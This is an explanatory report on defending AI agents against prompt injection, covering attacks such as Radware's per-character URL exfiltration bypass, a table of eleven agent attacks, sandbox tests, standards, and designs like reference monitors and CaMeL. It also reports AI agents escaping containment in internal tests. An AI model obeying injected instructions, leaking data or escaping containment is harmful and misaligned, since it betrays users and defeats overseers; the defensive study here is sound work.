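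Radware then found a way around OpenAI's protection. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that earlier attacks had ChatGPT add stolen data to the end of a web address. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open only addresses it had been given, without changing them. The researchers therefore supplied a complete address for each letter and digit and one for spaces, so ChatGPT could spell out the stolen text by opening them in order. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that Radware told OpenAI about the new attack in September and that OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December.

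OpenAI's rule stopped ChatGPT from altering addresses, as intended, and a test would have confirmed this. Data could still leak, however, because the rule blocked only one route and left the model able to follow a stranger's instructions.

Microsoft had similar trouble with EchoLeak. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that the company took nearly five months to fix the flaw. It first tried to block the attack's pathways in each affected app, but that failed. It had a patch ready in April but delayed it because its engineers found more flaws in May.

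The difference in speed proves little, since adding a missing check to one website is a much smaller job than changing ChatGPT or Copilot. Conventional repairs can fail too. AWS's first attempt to fix the package-name flaw failed, but AWS could then remove the cause by quoting each name. Developers have no equivalent fix for a language model. They can block the known attack routes, make attacks less likely to succeed and limit the harm, but they should keep the underlying weakness on their list of open risks after closing the report.

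### Standards and law

Most of the published rules for secure AI development are voluntary. The table gives their status in December 2026.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| UK–US guidelines for AI (2023) | Voluntary |
| NIST's secure software framework (2022) and AI profile (2024) | Voluntary unless a contract requires them |
| ETSI's baseline, EN 304 223 (2025) | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
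| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting | Binding since 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: product design | Binding from 11 December 2027 |

In 2023, CISA and the UK's NCSC published joint guidelines for developing secure AI systems, which 23 cyber security organisations endorsed. The guidelines are mainly for companies that provide AI systems, including those that, like the refund agent's supplier, use another company's model. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the ETSI baseline to these guidelines and to a UK code of practice.

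The baseline sets out 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Its requirements use the word "shall", but they bind only organisations that have agreed to follow them. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard.

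In the United States, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* covers all kinds of software. It describes results, such as protecting code from tampering, and leaves organisations to choose their methods. Booth and colleagues' guidance is the AI profile of this framework. NIST released a draft update to the framework in December 2025 and planned to finish it by the end of March, but on 13 April its website still listed the 2022 version as final.

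NIST has not finished a set of controls for AI agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI. As of 20 October 2026, the project's page offered only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts and classifications. According to *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST plans a volume on agents and expects to complete the series in 2027 if resources allow.

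US federal agencies used to require software suppliers to attest that they followed certain practices from the framework. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) ended that requirement on 23 January. Vought, the White House budget director, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to set its own rules. Agencies may still ask for the attestation or a component list.

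In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner disputes the claim of burden. He heads SAFECode, an industry group for secure development, and says that any organisation with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the framework's requirements. He answers only half of Vought's criticism. If mature suppliers would pass anyway, the form could improve security only among less mature ones, and neither Lipner nor Vought gives evidence about those suppliers.

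NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act legally requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller report within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a patch or workaround becomes available. Letting the deadline run from a workaround suits prompt injection, which may never have a complete patch. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on sale.

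According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules can cost a company €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the Act generally excludes software that users only access remotely, unless it supports the functions of a product the Act covers. A coding agent that programmers install on their computers is probably covered, while a refund agent that runs on its supplier's servers may not be. If the refund agent leaked European customers' addresses, the shop using it might still have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law.

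The Act's wording makes it difficult for makers to decide when to report prompt injection. A flaw becomes reportable only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. The maker of an installed assistant knows from the start that some prompt injections in emails will succeed, so it has to decide which successful attacks reveal a reportable flaw. Whatever it decides, an attack that steals a user's mail could count as a severe incident because it affects the product's ability to keep data confidential.

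### Adoption and effect

There is little evidence on whether companies follow these rules. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security software and benefits from alarm about the deadline, but it didn't run the survey. The figure predates the reporting duties and measures awareness rather than compliance.

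The evidence that these practices reduce compromises is weaker still. Neither the ETSI baseline nor NIST's AI profile reports whether products built to it are compromised less often. The best support for secure by design comes from older software. David C writes that websites now rarely have SQL injection flaws, after better defaults and methods replaced the unsafe ones. Yet SQL injection was still among the common flaw types in Cisco Talos's 2025 count of the public vulnerability catalogue. Both can be true because the catalogue covers far more than websites and doesn't show how many sites have each flaw. Better defaults seem to have made SQL injection much rarer where developers adopted them, but that depended on a complete technical fix, which prompt injection lacks.

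## Limiting the damage when the model cannot be trusted

Nobody can guarantee that the refund agent's model will never follow a stranger's instructions, so the kitchen shop needs limits that hold even when it does. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that engineers should treat any agent's model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the software around it. Operating systems already handle programs this way. They stop a program from opening another user's files without permission, whether or not the program is malicious.

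Limits of this kind work regardless of why the model makes a bad request. For example, a rule that blocks refunds above $100 works equally well whether an attacker tricked the model or the model misread an email. Models that resist attacks are still useful because they send fewer bad requests to the software that has to catch them.

### The reference monitor

A *reference monitor* is a component outside the model that checks every requested action against a fixed policy before it happens. If the coffee-machine email fools the model into requesting a $640 refund, the monitor refuses the request because it exceeds the shop's $100 limit. The monitor doesn't read the email, so the email's wording can't affect the decision. Computer scientists usually trace the idea to Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), which he wrote for the US Air Force.

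A monitor is useful only if attackers can't go around it. *Complete mediation*, a principle from a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, requires a check on every request. If the shop's monitor checked refunds but not emails, an attacker could make the agent email the bookkeeper, who cancels invoices when a request comes from the support address. The ticket-sorting agent in the Five Eyes agencies' example broke this principle by relying on stored authorisation decisions.

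The agent must also be unable to tamper with the monitor. The monitor, the policy, the operating system and any sandbox belong to the *trusted computing base*, the parts of a system that have to work correctly for its rules to be enforced. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends keeping these parts small, which leaves fewer flaws for an attacker to find. The attacker may be the agent itself, so the trusted parts have to withstand hostile requests from it.

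The paper advises against using a second model as the monitor. Nobody can state exactly which requests a model will allow, and an attacker can write text that fools both models. By this standard, the automated check on Anthropic's coding agent is a helpful filter but not a reference monitor.

Deciding where to put the monitor can be hard. The payment company can see the card and the amount of a refund, but not which item the customer complained about. The shop's own code can look up the item, but an attacker who steals the payment credential can bypass that code. The shop therefore needs both an amount limit at the payment company and a check on the item in its own code.

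### Information-flow control

*Information-flow control* enforces rules about where information may go, such as Denning's. It labels each piece of data, keeps the label on anything that software derives from it, and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. In 1975, a year before Denning published her rules, Saltzer and Schroeder described the aim of controlling information after its release.

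Labels can protect both secrecy and integrity. A customer's address could carry the label "only for this customer", and the refund agent's code would block it from emails to anyone else. The text of an incoming email could carry the label "untrusted", and the code would not use any figure from it as a refund amount.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies these principles to eleven published attacks on agents. All eleven violated secure information flow, and the table lists the other principles that each one violated. *Tamper resistance* means that an attacker can't alter the trusted parts, and *human weak link* means that a design must account for people's mistakes.

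| Target | What the attack did | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent | Put the agent's files on the public internet | Least privilege |
| Devin again | Sent stored keys to an attacker | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT for Mac | Planted a memory that leaked later conversations | Least privilege, tamper resistance |
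| Amp, a coding agent | Had the agent edit its own settings so that it would run an attacker's code | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Ran a script in the user's browser and stole the login token | Complete mediation |
| AI tools for the command line | Printed hidden codes that the user's terminal carried out | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent | Copied personal details from a logged-in site to an attacker's page | Human weak link |
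| Cursor | Leaked keys after reading a malicious project ticket | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | Leaked keys through the "ping" command | Least privilege |
| An agent that operates a computer | Pasted a command from a web page into the terminal and ran it | Least privilege, human weak link |

For ChatGPT for Mac and Cursor, the table follows the paper's descriptions of the attacks, which name more principles than its own summary does.

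The analysis shows that these attacks had familiar causes, but it is weaker evidence that the principles would have prevented them without unacceptable drawbacks. Most of the attacks stole data, which violates secure information flow almost by definition. Ten of the eleven also come from one security blog, Embrace the Red, which is among the paper's listed affiliations. Several of the defences the paper suggests are, by its own account, still research problems. For example, it suggests limiting Devin to a safe range of network ports, but says the safe range may depend on the task.

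### Sandboxes with restricted networks

A *sandbox* is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends running a coding agent in a container, a common kind of sandbox, where the agent can access only the current project and a firewall blocks connections to all but approved addresses. The refund agent could run in a sandbox that connects only to the mail server, the order database, the courier, the payment company and the model's host.

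A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing the data and tools the sandbox lets it use. If the project contains a file of passwords and the agent can browse untrusted websites, an attacker may still get the passwords out. The refund agent must be able to send email, so it could send a customer's address to a stranger without contacting any forbidden server.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested how well such barriers work by trying 16 attacks on the open-source assistant OpenClaw and three similar agents. Some attacks used a malicious add-on, and others came from a person with permission to message the agent. The researchers restored a clean copy of the system before each test and watched the agent's actions from inside the operating system rather than relying on its replies. They counted an attack as successful if it worked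 at least once in three tries.

| Agent | Design | Succeeded | Failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Broad features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security first | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Very little code | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |

Sandboxing clearly helped against the five attacks that tried to reach protected files, settings or credentials. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, but only one worked on IronClaw, one on NemoClaw and none on Nanobot. However, a sandbox around a whole agent doesn't separate its users, and no agent prevented one user from stealing another's data. None stopped an attacker from sending messages through the agent either.

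The totals are only a rough guide to which agent is safest. Four attacks didn't apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer features, and a stolen password counts the same as a leaked list of users. The tests also used the recommended default settings, so an expert could have made some of the agents safer. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the IronClaw attacks with two other models, most still worked, though some needed new wording. This supports putting security in the software around the model.

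### Permissions for one task at a time

If an agent uses one credential for every task, any malicious email that gets through can give the attacker access to everything that credential allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it may take there. The guide advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

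One way to limit the damage is to issue a new permission for each task. When an email about order 1042 arrives, the shop's code could create a permission to read that order and refund it once, valid for ten minutes. An attacker who hijacked the model with that email could not open order 1043. The code has to choose the order by matching the order number to the sender's address, because an attacker who hijacked the model could control any choice left to it.

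Pirch and colleagues suggest a similar scheme for add-ons. Each add-on would declare what access it needs, and the software running the agent would enforce that declaration every time the add-on used a tool. A weather add-on, for example, has no reason to read private email. IronClaw has only four broad permissions of this kind. Finer permissions would protect more, but users would have to approve more requests, and they tend to approve too much.

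### Limits and automatic stops

Some attacks stay within the permissions for each task, so the shop also needs limits on total refunds. An hourly limit alone lets a patient attacker continue for days. The shop could add a yearly limit for each customer and a daily limit for the whole product. It could also add an *automatic stop*, which switches off unattended refunds when they reach a limit and leaves them off until a person has investigated.

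The details determine whether these limits work:

- The component that holds the payment credential should enforce them.
- All copies of the agent should share one counter, or an attacker could use up a separate limit on each copy.
- The counter should reserve the money before the payment goes out, or two simultaneous requests could both claim the last $100.
- Refused requests should count too, since an honest email seldom leads the agent to ask for another customer's order.

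An attacker could trigger the stop on purpose. To limit the harm, the shop can have the agent go back to drafting refunds for a clerk, which is slower but keeps work going. Honest customers could also trigger the stop in January, when many people return gifts. If the shop raises the limit for January, the higher limit should expire on a set date, or it may well stay in place all year.

Spending limits don't protect secrets. To protect them, the shop could limit how many customers' records the product can open for each email, and one is usually enough.

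### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple test for whether an agent may work unattended. Until they can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

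Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs to use private data, read untrusted content, and either communicate with the outside or change records should have a person supervising it, or some other reliable check. The rule draws on the "lethal trifecta" of the programmer Simon Willison, who warned against combining the first two with outside communication. Meta's rule also covers changing records, so it applies to a false refund as well as a leak.

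Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could tell it to forward private messages to an attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read emails only from trusted senders, by keeping it away from real private data, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft.

The refund agent needs all three properties because it has to read strangers' emails, look up their orders, and pay and reply to them. The shop can still divide the work so that no single model has all three. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends the same approach for coding. One session studies the private code and writes a list of questions, another searches the web for answers without access to the code, and a third uses the answers to fix the program. A person reads the file that passes between sessions, because an answer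 from the web could carry an attacker's instructions into the third session, which has access to the private code.

Meta also allows an agent to change properties partway through a session. It could browse the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. This is safe only if the agent can also no longer change important records, because it has already read the attacker's text.

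The rule is easy to apply but has limits, which Meta acknowledges. It doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and a supervisor may approve a dangerous action without reading it.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers and others published in 2025, lets an agent use untrusted text while limiting what that text can affect. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A *privileged* model plans the work but never sees untrusted text, and a *quarantined* model reads untrusted text but has no tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, this separation protects the choice of steps but not the data that passes between them. CaMeL adds labels to protect that data.

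For example, the shop's manager might ask an assistant to email the October sales report to the accountant, using the address in her latest message.

1. The privileged model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds the message, extracts an address, opens the report and sends it.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time.
3. The quarantined model reads the message and returns an address.
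4. The interpreter labels the address with its source, and the report with the people who may read it.
5. Before the report goes out, a policy checks that the recipient is one of those people.

If an attacker has forged the message, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. But the message can't add a step to the program, which the privileged model has already written. The policy then blocks the email because the attacker isn't on the list of permitted readers.

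*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical account of what labels can guarantee. If the system labels data as untrusted, changes to that data can't influence any value that passes a test for being trusted. The protection still depends on the policy. In the paper's email example, the policy requires the subject and body to be trusted, but not the recipient's address. An attacker could redirect the email but not rewrite it, so a confidential email would need a stricter policy.

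*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) identifies other gaps. CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, and it doesn't check the final answer, which could repeat an attacker's instruction to a person who then follows it. Information can also leak indirectly. If a program fetches a harmless web page once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can see the website's log can learn the number by counting the visits.

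### CaMeL's results and costs

Researchers often test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that include prompt injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of these attacks and completes a comparable share of tasks. Tallam and Miller put the share of tasks completed at 67%.

A much larger test gave similar results on security but worse ones on usefulness. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 open-weight models and compared it with their own simpler design. Before the agent reads any outside text, CapLite locks in every action that could change something. It also requires each recipient, amount and destination to appear in the user's request.

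| | No defence | CaMeL | CapLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks out of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 | 0 |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 59.4% | 24.9% | 28.1% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.2% | 27.2% | 29.0% |
| Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 | 17,100 |

Completion rates were low partly because 13 of the 15 models were small, and CaMeL needs a model that can write a working program. One model's programs failed to run in 68% of attempts. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the failure rate fell from 22.9% for the smallest model tested to 3.3% for the largest. The strongest current models would therefore probably complete many more tasks. CapLite's perfect security score doesn't mean the agent is fully secure, because the design doesn't control the wording of messages or protect the agent's final answer.

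CaMeL did better on usefulness but worse on security in a test with GPT-5.1, a stronger model. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 77.0% of tasks, compared with 98.4% without a defence, but stopped only 54.8% of attacks. The test used different attacks, and CaMeL's policies may not have covered them, in which case its guarantee about labels would not have helped.

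CaMeL is also slow. In *ToolFence* (2026), a task took 81.7 seconds on average with CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without it. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 without it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both papers promote rival defences, as do Xu and colleagues, but both found a large slowdown. Two extra minutes would hardly matter to a customer waiting for an email, but might make one leave a live chat.

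The cost rises further when an agent works through a computer screen, because an attacker can alter what the agent sees. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), running 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, cost $5.40 in model fees under CaMeL. Adding the most expensive check for altered screens raised the total to $18.37.

### Redesigning the refund agent

The shop can't use CaMeL or CapLite as they are, because both rely on the user's request being trustworthy, and the refund agent's requests come from strangers. But the agent's task hardly changes from one email to the next, so engineers can write the plan once, as ordinary code, and use a model only to interpret each email.

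| Part | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading model | One email | Fill in a form with the order number, the item and the type of complaint |
| Order lookup (code) | The order number and the sender's address | Fetch one order if the two match |
| Monitor (code) | The form, the order and past refunds | Approve the refund, refuse it or pass it to a clerk |
| Refund service (code) | An approved order and item | Refund the item to the original card |
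| Reply service (code) | The monitor's decision | Send a standard letter to the address on the order |

The reading model has no tools and no credentials. Code checks each field of the form it fills in and accepts only complaint types from a fixed list, so the attacker's sentences are not passed on. Only the refund service, which runs in a separate cloud account, holds the payment credential.

Before approving a refund, the monitor checks that:

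- the order contains the item, and nobody has refunded it already;
- the price in the order record, which sets the amount of the refund, is no more than $100;
- the courier's record is consistent with the complaint;
- the customer and the product are both within their limits.

If the coffee-machine email fools the reading model completely, the form reports a damaged coffee machine. The monitor finds the $640 price in the order record and passes the case to a clerk, who sees the shop's own records and not the false notice from head office. The email also can't make the product open another customer's order or save a false note, because no part of the product does either based on the model's output alone.

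The attacker can still claim that an undamaged $38 kettle arrived cracked and receive a refund. An ordinary lie would work as well as prompt injection for this fraud. To repeat it, the attacker has to buy more goods and stay within the limits. Someone who knew another customer's order number could forge that customer's address and request a refund, but the money and the letter would go to the customer. An attacker could also flood the mailbox. An attacker who took over the refund service through an ordinary software flaw would bypass the shop's limits but not the payment company's.

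The redesigned product still handles routine refunds without a person, but it is less flexible. It can't help someone who writes from an address other than the one on the order, or who describes a problem that isn't on the list. If clerks handled 10% of the 600 daily emails at five minutes each, the work would take five hours a day. A separate model with no access to orders could answer general questions about products. The code should remove links from that model's replies, because a stranger could forge a victim's address and try to get the shop to send the victim a scam.

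### Where outside limits fall short

Policies are hard to write for open-ended tasks. A program can enforce "no refunds above $100", but "don't share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive in each case. A developer could ask a model to write precise rules for each task, but the model may write bad ones. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that works this way, and attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. The rules were also too strict for legitimate tasks, and task completion without an attack fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for a way to verify that written rules match what people meant, which nobody has yet. This difficulty is a serious problem for general-purpose assistants, but it matters much less for the refund agent, which needs only a short list of rules.

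Labels can also spread until they block everything. A language model mixes all its input, so it is safest to assume that its output carries every label on that input. If the refund agent read an email, an order and its notes together, its reply would be both untrusted and private, and a strict policy would always block it. Dividing the work among models that each read very little slows this spread. Owners can also authorise exceptions, such as letting a customer's address appear in a letter to that customer. Researchers hope to measure how much each input affects a model's output, but that work is at an early stage.

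These limits make agents less useful, as the test results show. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences can't support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads, such as "do what the accountant's email asks". Some designers accept this loss openly. Willison welcomed a 2025 paper whose design patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Tallam and Miller suggest a compromise in which reading public data needs only a light check, while sending email or money needs the full checks and a person's approval. That seems sensible, provided the owner has correctly identified the harmful actions.

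The most worrying objection is that capable agents may find gaps in the barriers. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their containment and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that such failures come from incomplete barriers and don't show that containment is impossible. It adds that engineers can tighten fixed rules without weakening them elsewhere. Unlike retraining a model, removing an action from the permitted list ensures that everything the rules already blocked stays blocked, provided the enforcement works.

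The reply is right about the rules, but the software that enforces them can have flaws. An agent needs to find only one gap that the builder missed, and Pirch and colleagues found gaps even in an agent designed for security. As models get better at finding software flaws, a single barrier will protect less. The shop is safer with several barriers that don't share a weakness, such as its own monitor and the payment company's limit.

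### Choosing not to deploy

An organisation can also decide not to use an agent. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, recommends this for many of the tasks companies now give to agents. Two of its researchers showed that when a user asks agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check someone else's code for security problems, instructions hidden in the code can make the agents run malicious commands on the user's computer. The agents' existing safeguards didn't prevent this.

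The institute advises against using an agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems, if other software acts on its output without checking it, or if its output informs safety-critical decisions. It doesn't accept human oversight as a remedy when people are in a hurry, because they may approve whatever the agent proposes. It advises against using agents at all for cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

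The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed or whether a well-built monitor outside the agent would contain it. The advice is still reasonable where one successful attack would be disastrous.

The original refund agent fails the institute's test because it reads strangers' emails and has credentials for the order database and the payment system. The redesigned agent arguably passes, because the model that reads the emails can't run code and has no credentials, and other software checks its output before acting on it. But that model now only fills in a form. Customers could do this themselves on the shop's website by choosing an order and a complaint from a menu, so the shop needs the model only if enough customers prefer to write an email.
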